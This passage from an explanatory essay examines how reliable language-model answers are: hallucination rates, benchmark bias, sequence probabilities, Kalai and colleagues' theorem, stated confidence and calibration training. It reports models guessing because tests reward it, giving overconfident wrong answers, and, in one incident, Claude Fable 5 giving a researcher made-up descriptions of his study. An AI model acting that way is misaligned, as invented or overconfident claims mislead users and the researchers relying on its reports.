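Dividing the questions more finely soon leaves too few in each group. The current version averages about 71 questions per topic. If a model answered all 71 and got 70% right, that figure would be uncertain by about 11 points either way. Jackson and colleagues similarly consider the 600 questions they made public from the original set too few to judge a model on a single field.

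### From a hallucination rate to a probability

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, a 2026 news article, reports a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, but this does not mean that 86% of the model's answers are false.

GPT-5.5's accuracy was 57%, the highest of any model at the time. Out of 100 questions, then, it answered 57 correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43, or 37 questions, and a partly correct answer or none to the remaining six. A full answer from GPT-5.5 therefore has about a 61% chance of being true (57 out of 94).

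(The article gives the 86% for a slightly lower reasoning setting than the 57%. The difference hardly matters, because Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results for April 2026 put the higher setting's index at 20, which also implies a hallucination rate of 86%.)

In general, if *A* is a model's accuracy and *H* its hallucination rate, the chance that one of its answers is true is:

A ÷ (A + H(1 − A))

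The formula leaves out partly correct answers, but they make little difference for GPT-5.5. Even if all six remaining responses were partly correct, counting them as false would lower the result to 57%, and counting them as true would raise it to 63%.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a much lower hallucination rate, 36%, and an index of 26. Together these imply that out of 100 questions, it answered about 46 correctly and 20 incorrectly, so about 70% of its full answers were true. The two models' hallucination rates differ by 50 points, but the chances that a given answer is true differ by only nine points.

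The same calculation works for other models. In the table, an asterisk marks a figure worked out from the model's index and its other published rate.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 81% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 86% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Original | 46%* | 36% | 70% |
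| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Original | 55%* | 50% | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 69%* | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59%* | 11% | 93% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model when the test came out, yet more than half of its answers were false. It kept its rate down by declining most of the questions it couldn't answer, but it got so few right that its wrong answers still outnumbered its correct ones. GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times as high, but its answers were about as likely to be true as Haiku's.

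In September 2026, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* board, at 1%. If a model with that rate answered only 1% of the questions correctly, about half of the answers it gave would be true. If it answered 50% correctly, 99% of them would be true. The hallucination rate alone is therefore almost no help in judging whether a given answer is true.

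Accuracy alone can also mislead. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, so someone who wants as many right answers as possible, and can check them, might prefer Claude. A reader who can't check should have more confidence in an answer from Gemini 4 Carbon, which fails to give a full answer to more than a third of the questions but is seldom wrong when it gives one.

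### Why hard questions mislead about ordinary ones

GPT-5.5's 39% error rate comes from questions chosen to be hard, so its error rate in ordinary use may be different. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried each one on models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. Selecting questions this way lowers scores. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets all 60 easy ones and 20 of the 40 hard ones right. It scores 80%, but it would score 50% if the testers removed the easy questions.

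*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) compares tests of this sort to driving lessons where the instructor keeps returning to the difficult manoeuvres. A learner who stalls on half of their hill starts in a lesson may still drive to work for a month without stalling. The lesson shows the driver's weaknesses, but it wasn't designed to measure how often the driver will get into trouble.

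Test conditions also differ from ordinary use in ways that could raise or lower the error rate. Many chatbots can search the web, which may help with obscure facts. But few users tell a chatbot that they would rather have no answer than a wrong one, and without that instruction a model may well guess more often. The test questions are also in English and draw heavily on American and British sources, so the results may be a poor guide to a claim about a minor Flemish engraver.

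Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, state that a test estimates reliability only for inputs like those tested. They also warn against confusing a model with the system around it. In one study they discuss, GPT-4 planned how to rearrange toy blocks, and 40 of its 100 initial plans were valid. When a separate program checked the plans and sent the faulty ones back for revision, the number rose to 88. Someone using GPT-4 without the checking program should therefore expect the lower figure. Similarly, a score for a model alone may be wrong for a chatbot that searches before it answers.

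AA-Omniscience is still of some use for the Haverbeke sentence. An obscure engraver's birth year is a hard question, so a model's error rate on similar questions may well be closer to its rate on the test than to its rate in everyday conversation. But this is a judgement based on resemblance, and the test has no category for minor engravers to check it against.

### Estimating reliability for one user's questions

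Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of the 0.2 prevented by fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. The number of faults in a program is therefore a poor guide to how often it will fail, which depends on how people use it.

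Software engineers describe that use with an operational profile, a list of the kinds of task a system will face and how often each will come up. Zhao argues that language models need the same treatment. If somebody has measured the model's reliability on each kind of question, a user's overall reliability is:

(share of questions of kind 1 × reliability on kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × reliability on kind 2) + …

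Under the invented figures for artists, the share of true answers depends on what a user asks. Suppose a student asks mainly about well-known artists, with 30% of questions about their dates, 60% about other facts, and 5% for each kind of question about obscure artists. About 92% of the answers the student receives will be true. A cataloguer of old prints asks the same model mainly about obscure artists, with 50% of questions about their dates, 30% about other facts, and 10% for each kind of question about well-known artists. Only about 59% of the answers the cataloguer receives will be true. Neither user would learn much from the model's overall 86%.

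Testers can also use a difficult test, with more hard questions than users ask, if they weight the results for each kind of question by how often it occurs in use. This works only if the test includes some of every kind of question users ask. If it has no easy questions, weighting can't make up for their absence.

Zhao would answer Magnus that a percentage makes sense if it is given for a particular version of the model and kind of use, with a measure of uncertainty. So far this is more a research programme than a method. Somebody would still have to work out how to describe what a user asks, judge the answers and decide when a change to the model makes the old figures worthless.

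Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose a more definite method, called HIP-LLM, in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. It sorts questions into fields and then into narrower kinds within each field. Results for one kind of question can inform the estimate for another in the same field, as skill in Python is some evidence of skill in C++, which helps when a narrow group has little data. A model's record on obscure painters could help to estimate its reliability on obscure engravers, if there is reason to think the two are alike.

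People can reasonably start a Bayesian calculation from different beliefs, so HIP-LLM also runs the calculation from a set of them and reports the range of results instead of a single figure.

A simplified version shows what this could do for the reader who thought the model's reliability on obscure birth years lay somewhere between 0.3 and 0.95. Suppose this starting belief counts for as much as ten checked answers. If somebody then checks 20 of the model's birth years for minor engravers and finds 14 correct, the estimate is:

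(10 × starting belief + 14) ÷ (10 + 20)

A starting belief of 0.3 gives an estimate of 0.57, and one of 0.95 gives 0.78. If somebody checks 200 and finds 140 correct, the starting belief hardly matters, and the estimates range only from 0.68 to 0.71. The true rate is less certain than this narrow range suggests, because another 200 engravers might have given a figure several points higher or lower. HIP-LLM also tracks that uncertainty.

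The method assumes the user asks each question in a new session, so earlier answers can't affect later ones. It therefore doesn't apply to Magnus's conversation about inductive risk. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues accept this limit and say that long conversations need a different kind of model.

### What the range means for one sentence

A range is most useful when every value in it leads to the same decision. If the probability that Haverbeke's birth year is correct lies between 0.57 and 0.78, a reader who would accept it at anything above 0.5 can accept it, and a reader who needs 0.95 can reject it. The range doesn't decide the matter for a reader who needs 0.7, so it makes sense for that reader to check more engravers or look for another source.

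The user's own mix of questions helps to estimate how often the model will be wrong before anyone knows what the next question is, which is useful to somebody deciding whether to use the model at all. A single sentence should be judged by the model's record on that kind of question. Once the student has asked about Haverbeke, the 92% no longer applies, because most of it came from questions about famous artists. If the student and the cataloguer receive the same sentence from the same model in reply to the same question, they should give it the same probability, which is 35% on the invented figures.

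Predicting many answers also differs from judging one. HIP-LLM defines reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. If a model is right 90% of the time on some kind of question, it has about a 35% chance of answering ten independent questions correctly. Now suppose the reader doesn't know the model's accuracy but thinks it equally likely to be 80% or 100%. The average is still 90%, so the probability that a single answer is right doesn't change. But the chance of ten right answers rises to about 55%, because the model may be one that never fails. Somebody relying on ten answers therefore needs to know how uncertain the accuracy is. For a single sentence, the average is enough, provided the reader has grounds for the probabilities given to each possible accuracy.

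Readers can sometimes improve on the average error rate by considering which answer the model gave. In the study of toy blocks, GPT-4 also judged whether 100 plans were valid. It recognized 54 of the 55 valid plans but only 7 of the 45 invalid ones, so 61% of its verdicts were right. When GPT-4 called a plan invalid, it was right seven times out of eight. When it called a plan valid, it was right only 59% of the time, hardly better than the 55% a reader would get by assuming every plan was valid. Since the reader can see which verdict GPT-4 gave, there is no reason to use the average.

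Apart from a possible bias towards round numbers, nothing visible in a birth year separates correct answers from incorrect ones, so any group of answers defined by what the reader can see will contain both.

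## Why the probability of the words is not the probability of truth

A reader can't judge whether a birth year is right from the sentence alone, but the model that wrote it also computed a probability for each word. Chatbots don't normally display these probabilities, though developers can often get them. The probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its claim, so a probability of 0.13 doesn't mean the sentence is 13% likely to be true.

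### Multiplying the words

The probability that a model assigns to a particular string of words is its sequence probability. It is a product with one factor for each word:

P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

Each factor also depends on the question. (Models work with pieces of words, but whole words make the arithmetic easier.)

Suppose someone asks a model when Haverbeke was born, and the right answer is 1634. Half the time the model replies with just a year, and the other half it starts a sentence with "He". Either way, when it reaches the year, it gives 1634 a probability of 0.4 and 1643 a probability of 0.3.

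| Answer | Calculation | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|
| "1634" (true) | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| "1643" (false) | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| "He was born in 1634" (true) | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.13 |
| "He was born in 1643" (false) | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.10 |

The false answer "1643" scores higher than the true answer "He was born in 1634", even though the model gives 1634 a higher probability than 1643 in both forms. The score is the product of the word probabilities, so each extra word lowers it, even though the extra words have nothing to do with the date.

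Averaging over the words doesn't solve this, because predictable words like "was" and "in" raise the average even when the sentence is false. The per-word (geometric) average is 0.66 for the true sentence and 0.15 for the bare "1643", but it is 0.63 for the false sentence, which is higher than the 0.20 for the true bare answer.

Unusual wording has a larger effect. If the model gives "came" a probability of 0.002 after "He", then "He came into the world in 1634" can score at most 0.5 × 0.002 × 0.4, or 0.0004. That is less than 1/300 of the score for "1643".

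A true claim can also get a lower probability than a false one because its probability is split among the different ways to write it. Suppose Haverbeke was born in Antwerp, and the model gives "Antwerp" a probability of 0.3, the Dutch "Antwerpen" 0.2, the French "Anvers" 0.1 and "Delft" 0.4. "Delft" is the most probable answer, but the three names for Antwerp total 0.6. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) defines the probability of an event as the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that describe it. Nobody can list every such string, so practical methods collect several answers and group them by meaning.

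### What the total might estimate

Adding up the probabilities of the paraphrases removes the effect of wording, but it doesn't settle what the total estimates. Wagner and Abend distinguish how often people write something, how often it happens, and which answer is best to give. They use a biased coin as an example. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, but 75% of written reports say "heads" because writers prefer to report heads. A model that imitates text should write "heads" 75% of the time, while a model that describes the coin should give heads a probability of 60%. A model that has to guess the next toss should always say heads, which will be right 60% of the time. If it said heads in only 60% of its guesses, it would be right just 52% of the time.

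Pretraining trains a model to match how often people write things, which can differ a lot from how things are. People seldom mention that a banana is yellow, and earlier research that Wagner and Abend cite found language models biased towards describing bananas as green. Wagner and Abend also imagine a model that reproduces the distribution of American opinion about the shape of the Earth. It would tell about one user in ten, perhaps with complete confidence, that the Earth is flat.

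Frequency can also understate how likely a claim is to be true. If 60 of 100 independent writers say Haverbeke was born in 1634 and the other 40 each give a different year, 1634 is almost certainly right, even though its frequency is only 60%.

Later training, by contrast, mostly teaches the model to give the best answer. If 1634 is the best guess, a model trained to be accurate should write it every time, whether that year is 95% or 40% likely to be right. The model should express any doubt in words, as in "I think he was born in 1634, but I'm not sure". A probability close to 1 may therefore mean only that no other year was a better guess. For this reason, Wagner and Abend criticize the many studies that treat sequence probability as a measure of confidence.

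Their argument is about what sequence probabilities should mean under ideal training, and they ran no experiments. In practice, a model might still tend to give true sentences higher probabilities than false ones, even if those probabilities don't equal the chance that the sentences are true.

### Whether the probabilities could be unrelated to truth

Bouyamourn (2023) argues in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* that what a model learns can be statistically independent of whether its sentences are true.

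He assumes that each string describes exactly one state of the world, that the model outputs the most probable string given its training text and the prompt, and that the model never observes which states of the world are real. The proof then compares possible worlds that produce the same text. For example, two histories could leave exactly the same documents even though Haverbeke was born in 1634 in one and in 1641 in the other. Training on those documents would produce the same model in both histories, and it would write the same sentence about his birth, which must be false in at least one of them. The most probable sentence therefore need not be true.

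A second theorem extends this to training text that contains only true sentences. Every sentence in the text can be true in two histories, while a new sentence that the model writes is true in only one of them.

Both theorems follow from the assumptions, but they establish only that a false output is always possible. Bouyamourn says this himself and adds that the result does not mean models always hallucinate. To estimate a probability, a reader would also need to know how often different facts produce the same documents. If Haverbeke had been born in 1641, a parish clerk would probably have written 1641, later dictionaries would have copied it, and a model trained on them would be more likely to write 1641. Bouyamourn concedes in a footnote that encyclopedia authors have already turned facts about the world into text. His proof would apply equally to a historian who knows the seventeenth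 century only from documents, but it would not show that the historian's dates are unrelated to what happened.

If sequence probability were independent of truth, knowing a sentence's sequence probability would never change the odds that the sentence is true. Researchers can test for independence by comparing the sequence probabilities of right and wrong answers.

### What the measurements found

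In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) made this comparison with small open models, the largest with about eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They tested the models on six sets of questions on subjects including mathematics, science, medicine and programming.

Within most sets of questions, more probable answers were more often correct. The link was strongest for mathematics problems. The main exception was a test of whether models follow instructions, such as rules about format, where pretrained models' more probable answers were less often correct. These results show that probability and correctness were not independent for these models and questions. They don't contradict Bouyamourn's theorems, because a link that holds on average doesn't guarantee anything about a particular sentence.

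The correlations can make the link between probability and accuracy look stronger than it is for single answers. To calculate some of them, Zenn and Geiping sorted answers into ten groups by probability and compared the groups' averages. If accuracy rose in even steps from 45% in the lowest group to 55% in the highest, that correlation could be almost perfect, even though an answer from the top group would be only ten percentage points more likely to be right than one from the bottom.

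The link between an answer's probability and its correctness mostly vanished when Zenn and Geiping compared 32 answers to the same question. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, and it averaged about zero on every set except the mathematics problems. Giving more probable answers extra weight in a vote often did worse than counting every answer equally. So if a model answers "1634" once and "1643" once, these results give little reason to prefer the one with the higher sequence probability. The evidence is indirect, though, because the tests did not focus on short answers about obscure facts.

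A likely explanation is that sequence probability mainly separates easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model gives high-probability answers to easy questions and gets 90% of them right, but gives low-probability answers to hard questions and gets 30% right. Probability will then predict correctness across the whole set, even if it doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question.

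In that case, sequence probability could help the reader choose a reference class. If the Haverbeke sentence scores much lower than the same model's similarly worded answers to similar questions, the question is probably hard for the model, and the reader should trust the answer less. The score means little without those answers for comparison.

The link was also stronger where the models were more accurate. Across models and question sets, Zenn and Geiping found a correlation between accuracy and the strength of the link of 0.66 for pretrained models and 0.59 for models with further training. Sequence probability may therefore help least with the questions that models most often get wrong, which could well include questions about minor engravers.

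Making a model's text more probable did not reliably make it more accurate either. Zenn and Geiping tested eight decoding methods, which are rules for choosing words from the model's probabilities. Changing a method's settings nearly always produced more probable answers, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose.

### From recognizing errors to making them

Kalai and colleagues work out how many errors a model must make if it fits its training text well. They start with a collection of plausible sentences, some valid and the rest errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Real text contains mistakes, which should only add to the model's errors.

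They then set up a yes-or-no test of whether a sentence is valid. Half the sentences in the test follow the distribution of the training text, and half are errors chosen at random. A simple rule turns the language model into a judge: call a sentence valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They prove that:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

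Here V is the number of valid sentences, and δ (delta) is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the sentences above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

Suppose a person's birthday does not appear in the model's training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all, including the true one. Because the true date makes up half the test, the error rate on the test is 50%. With V = 1, E = 364 and δ = 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, when the model writes a date. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

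The factor of two comes from the two ways the rule can fail. A false sentence above the threshold makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/E, which is more than twice that share. The model writes a true sentence below the threshold too rarely. If δ is small, the missing probability must have gone to other sentences below the threshold, and nearly all of those are errors.

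δ, which Kalai and colleagues describe as a measure of calibration, compares the model with its training text rather than comparing stated probabilities with outcomes. Even a model that gives every possible string the same probability has a δ of zero. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if there were a mismatch, scaling the probabilities up or down would improve the fit to the text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large if the training text usually gave answers.

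The formula also implies that if a pretrained model with a small δ seldom writes errors, its probabilities must be good at separating valid sentences from random errors. This is of limited help to a reader, because random errors are mostly easy to reject, since the model gives most wrong years very little probability. The wrong years a reader sees are the ones the model wrote, and those tend to have high probabilities.

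### Facts that appear only once

The minimum error rate depends on how many facts are missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate the missing share with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birds in a naturalist's notebook belong to species that appear there only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet in the notebook.

In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions drawn from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are missing. For those people, the model can only guess or decline to answer. With at least 99% probability, the theorem gives:

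error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the term containing N subtracts about 12 percentage points, so the minimum is about 8% even if δ is zero. With 100 million examples, it subtracts about 1.5 points, and the minimum is about 18%. The statement that a model will get at least 20% wrong is therefore an approximation for very large collections of text.

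The theorem uses the facts that appear once in the training text only to estimate how many facts are missing from it. It does not imply that a model will get those facts wrong. If one dictionary in the training text gives Haverbeke's birth year, the model may have learned it. The theorem also assumes that the right answers follow no pattern. This is reasonable for birthdays, but less so for an engraver's birth year, because the dates of his prints narrow the possibilities.

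### Why tests reward a guess

A model could avoid many of these errors by saying "I don't know", but that scores zero on most tests, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

One proposal is for a test to state a confidence threshold, t, and give one point for a right answer, zero for declining to answer, and a deduction of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is nine points. A model with a 40% chance of being right would then lose five points on average by answering (0.4 − 0.6 × 9), so it would do better to decline. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

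If a model reliably followed that rule in ordinary use, the fact that it answered would be good evidence that the answer was true. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, but do not claim that existing models have it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues have since published a peer-reviewed version of their argument in *Nature*. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) again traces unwarranted guessing to both next-word prediction and tests that count only accuracy.

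### Objections to the theorem

The theorem sets a minimum for a pretrained model's average error rate. It does not give the probability that a particular sentence is true, and most readers use models that have had further training. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are not inevitable in general, because a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

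Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* assumes calibration. Wagner and Abend object to this assumption because they see no reason why a system meant to give accurate answers should produce each answer as often as it is likely to be right. The 2025 paper largely answers this objection. It explains why pretraining tends to make δ small without claiming that a small δ is desirable, and it accepts that later training can change δ.

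*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the claim that models hallucinate because tests reward guessing. It argues that a language model can only generate text, so rewards have no alternative behaviour to encourage and affect only the style of what it writes. But "I don't know" is also text, and for a reader it differs from an invented birth year in more than style. Models also differ widely in how often they decline questions on AA-Omniscience, which suggests that this behaviour is not fixed.

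It is fair to question how well such rewards can work, because rewarding a model for declining to answer will improve its answers only if something in the model differs between the questions it can answer and the ones it can't.

### How later training changes the numbers

Older evidence suggests that training after pretraining can damage calibration. In 2023, OpenAI published charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, where the only answers are A, B, C and D and wording hardly matters. The charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce responses that earn higher scores. Also in 2023, *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* cited earlier research for the view that training on human feedback tends to make models concentrate their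 probability on a few answers.

Wagner and Abend would expect this. In the simplest case, a model gets the most reward by putting all its probability on the best response, although developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. The probability of writing "1634" could then rise from 0.6 to nearly 1 without the answer becoming more likely to be true.

In 2026, Zenn and Geiping found that more probable answers were mostly more often correct in models with later training, whereas the results for pretrained models were more mixed. They found the difference surprising because pretrained models have a reputation for better calibration. But the results are compatible with later training harming calibration, because the correlations measure something closer to discrimination, which a model can keep even when it loses calibration.

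For example, a pretrained model might give a probability of 0.6 to answers that are right 60% of the time and 0.9 to answers that are right 90% of the time. After further training, it might give the same answers 0.95 and 0.99. The new numbers are badly calibrated, but they still rank the answers correctly. The size of this change in a current leading chatbot can't be determined from the results for GPT-4 or the small models in the 2026 study. Someone could measure it by checking enough of that chatbot's answers, and could then read 0.95 as a 60% chance of being right for the same model and kind of question.

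## What a model can reveal about its own sentences

Chatbots rarely display word probabilities, but a reader can ask follow-up questions. A reader who sees the claim that Joris Haverbeke was born in 1634 can ask the model how likely the claim is to be true, or open a new session and ask for the birth year again to see whether the answer changes. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can also examine the numbers it computes while processing the sentence.

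None of this is independent evidence, because it all comes from the model that wrote the sentence. It helps only if it tends to differ between true and false sentences. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the share of true–false pairs that a score ranks correctly. The AUROC was 50% for Anna and 100% for Ben.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest method is to ask the model to state its confidence in its answer as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot because it needs no special access.

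In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability the model gave to the word "True". This requires access to word probabilities, but the score doesn't fall just because a sentence is long, as the probability of a whole sentence does.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested a version of this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. The method ranked about 70% of pairs correctly. It seemed to work better in larger models, but all the models tested are now old.

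*Confidence Bench* (2026) gives more recent figures for stated confidence. In it, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. Some questions required precise arithmetic, picturing moving objects, or recalling an exact word from a well-known book. Others concerned things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

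Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence in each guess.

A reader who already knows a model's average accuracy has a more useful comparison: they can assign every answer that average as its probability of being true. If the accuracy is *A*, the resulting Brier score is *A* × (1 − *A*).

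| Model | Accuracy | Brier score from giving every answer the average | Brier score from the model's own numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.25 | 0.37 |

By this standard, Claude Opus 4.6's numbers are useful, and so are Claude Opus 4.1's, even though Opus 4.1 was one of the five models that did worse than 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's numbers are worse than useless if taken at face value. Nearly all of them were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100, and the model often gave the high ones to wrong answers.

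Part of the success may come from separating easy kinds of question from hard ones, as sequence probability seems to do. A model could earn a good Brier score that way even if its confidence didn't separate its right arithmetic answers from its wrong ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues don't report AUROC, either overall or within each kind of question, so their results don't show how much of the success comes from this. The prompt also defined 25 as a random guess, which may be why so many answers landed there. A question about Haverbeke's birth year has no answer options and no such hint.

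### What a confident answer is worth

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested leading models from six companies on 41 questions about invented financial documents. The models had to find the answers in a folder, and in the harder version the folder also held many irrelevant files. Each model answered every question three times and gave its confidence. The results for two models in the harder version were very different:

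| Stated confidence | Claude Fable 5: answers | Claude Fable 5: right | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | GPT-5.6 Sol: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 81 | 89% | 118 | 81% |
| 80–89 | 26 | 65% | 3 | 33% |
| 60–79 | 5 | 100% | 2 | 0% |
| Below 60 | 6 | 17% | 0 | – |

Claude Fable 5 got 81% of these answers right overall. A reader who knew the table could raise that estimate to 89% for an answer with a confidence of 90 or more, and lower it to 65% for one in the eighties. GPT-5.6 Sol got 79% right overall, and a confidence of 90 or more raises the estimate only to 81%, because it gave nearly every answer a confidence that high. If each band counts as a single score, Claude's confidence ranks about 70% of true–false pairs correctly and GPT's about 57%.

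In Sánchez's headline result, 72% of the six models' wrong answers came with a confidence of 80 or more. The share of confident answers that were wrong is a separate figure, and it was only 11% among Claude Fable 5's most confident answers.

The 72% is also unreliable. The grading program rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", and provisional regrading lowered the figure to about 50%. Regrading would change the percentages in the table too. More importantly for Haverbeke, these models had the evidence in front of them. Their confidence was about how well they had found and combined it, and the same models might be better or worse at judging their memory.

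In one mathematics study, a model's probabilities were very poorly calibrated but still discriminated between conjectures it could settle and those it couldn't. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each, then tried to settle them. Some turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

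The model's average stated probability for those was 62%, so it should have settled about 54, but it settled nine. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by saying 50% every time.

Even so, the model's estimates ranked 71% of pairs correctly. It settled four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use the estimates to choose which problem to work on, as long as they relied on the ranking and didn't treat the numbers as actual probabilities. With only nine successes, though, the 71% is uncertain by roughly 20 points either way. The model was also forecasting its future work, which may be harder than judging a sentence it has already written.

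### Why the numbers bunch together

Models use little of the scale when they state their confidence, which makes the number less informative. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three small open models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values for both right and wrong answers.

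An obvious remedy is to reward honest numbers during training. One existing method gives a model this reward for each answer:

z − (c − z)²

Here *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. A wrong answer stated at 0.9 loses 0.81 points, while one stated at 0.2 loses 0.04. When Wang and colleagues trained a model this way, its calibration improved but its AUROC did not. The model shifted between a few confidence values it used often until they matched its average accuracy, which is roughly Anna's method.

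This happens because such training strengthens whichever of the model's attempts earned a high reward. If the model states 0.95 in 99 attempts out of 100, it hardly ever tries 0.3, so it has almost no chance to learn that 0.3 would have earned a higher reward. Wang and colleagues prove that the strength with which training pushes the model towards or away from any number is at most proportional to how often the model already uses that number.

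Their remedy is to show the model a wide spread of numbers before the rewards begin. They collect 50 answers to each question and assign each answer a target confidence:

½ × (share of the 50 answers that are right) + ½ × (1 if this answer is right, 0 if it is wrong)

If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, the model's success rate on that question, but right and wrong answers now have different targets. Starting with these targets improved both calibration and discrimination under all five reward methods tested. The experiments used small models and concentrated on mathematics and reasoning, so they don't show how well this approach would work for birth years.

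### A number for each claim

A single probability for a whole answer can hide a mix of true and false claims. Claude Fable 5, while helping Sánchez prepare his paper, gave him accurate tables of his results and three made-up descriptions of his study, in much the same tone. This was a single incident, and he doesn't estimate a rate from it. But a reader of those replies would have wanted separate estimates for the tables and the descriptions.

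In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) present CURE, a method for training a model to state its confidence in each claim it makes. The model reasons about the question, lists the claims it might make and assigns a confidence to each. It then writes its reply using only the claims above a chosen threshold, and includes their confidence values. For an entry on Haverbeke, it might assign 0.9 to his being an engraver, 0.6 to Antwerp and 0.3 to 1634 as his birth year. With a threshold of 0.5, the reply would leave out the birth year.

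Liu and Wang train the model in three stages. They first teach it the format, using examples in which a fact-checking program has looked up the claims and another model has corrected the confidences. They then show it pairs of answers that make the same claims with different confidences, and train it to prefer the answer whose confidences fit the facts better. Because the claims are the same, the model can't improve by picking easier ones.

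The last stage rewards accuracy. Each claim earns one point if it is true and nothing if it is false, minus a fixed penalty of 0.6 in either case. A claim with a 70% chance of being true gains 0.1 points on average, and one with a 40% chance loses 0.2, so the model scores higher by leaving it out. The rewards in this stage don't apply to the words and numbers that express confidence.

Liu and Wang reward accuracy and honest confidence in separate stages because rewarding them together failed. In the combined version, the model gave about 95% of its claims a confidence above 0.9. As more of its claims became true, high confidence was usually correct, and the model stopped giving lower confidence to the false ones.

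The baseline for CURE was the untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the word probabilities of each claim used as the model's confidence. On a general test of factual answers, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67. On another test, it rose from 0.59 to 0.67, and the share of true claims rose from 75% to 90%.

Biographies are closest to the Haverbeke sentence, and the results on them were mixed. Training raised the share of true claims from 46% to 66%, but AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.68 and calibration got worse. CURE's Brier score was 0.27, and giving every claim 66% would have scored better, at 0.22. Liu and Wang point out that the untrained model looked well calibrated partly because it was often wrong and gave low confidence to everything. That may explain its calibration, but not why CURE was no better at ranking claims. A second small model, Qwen3-4B, became much better at ranking biographical claims,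 with AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.67, although only a quarter of its claims were true even after training.

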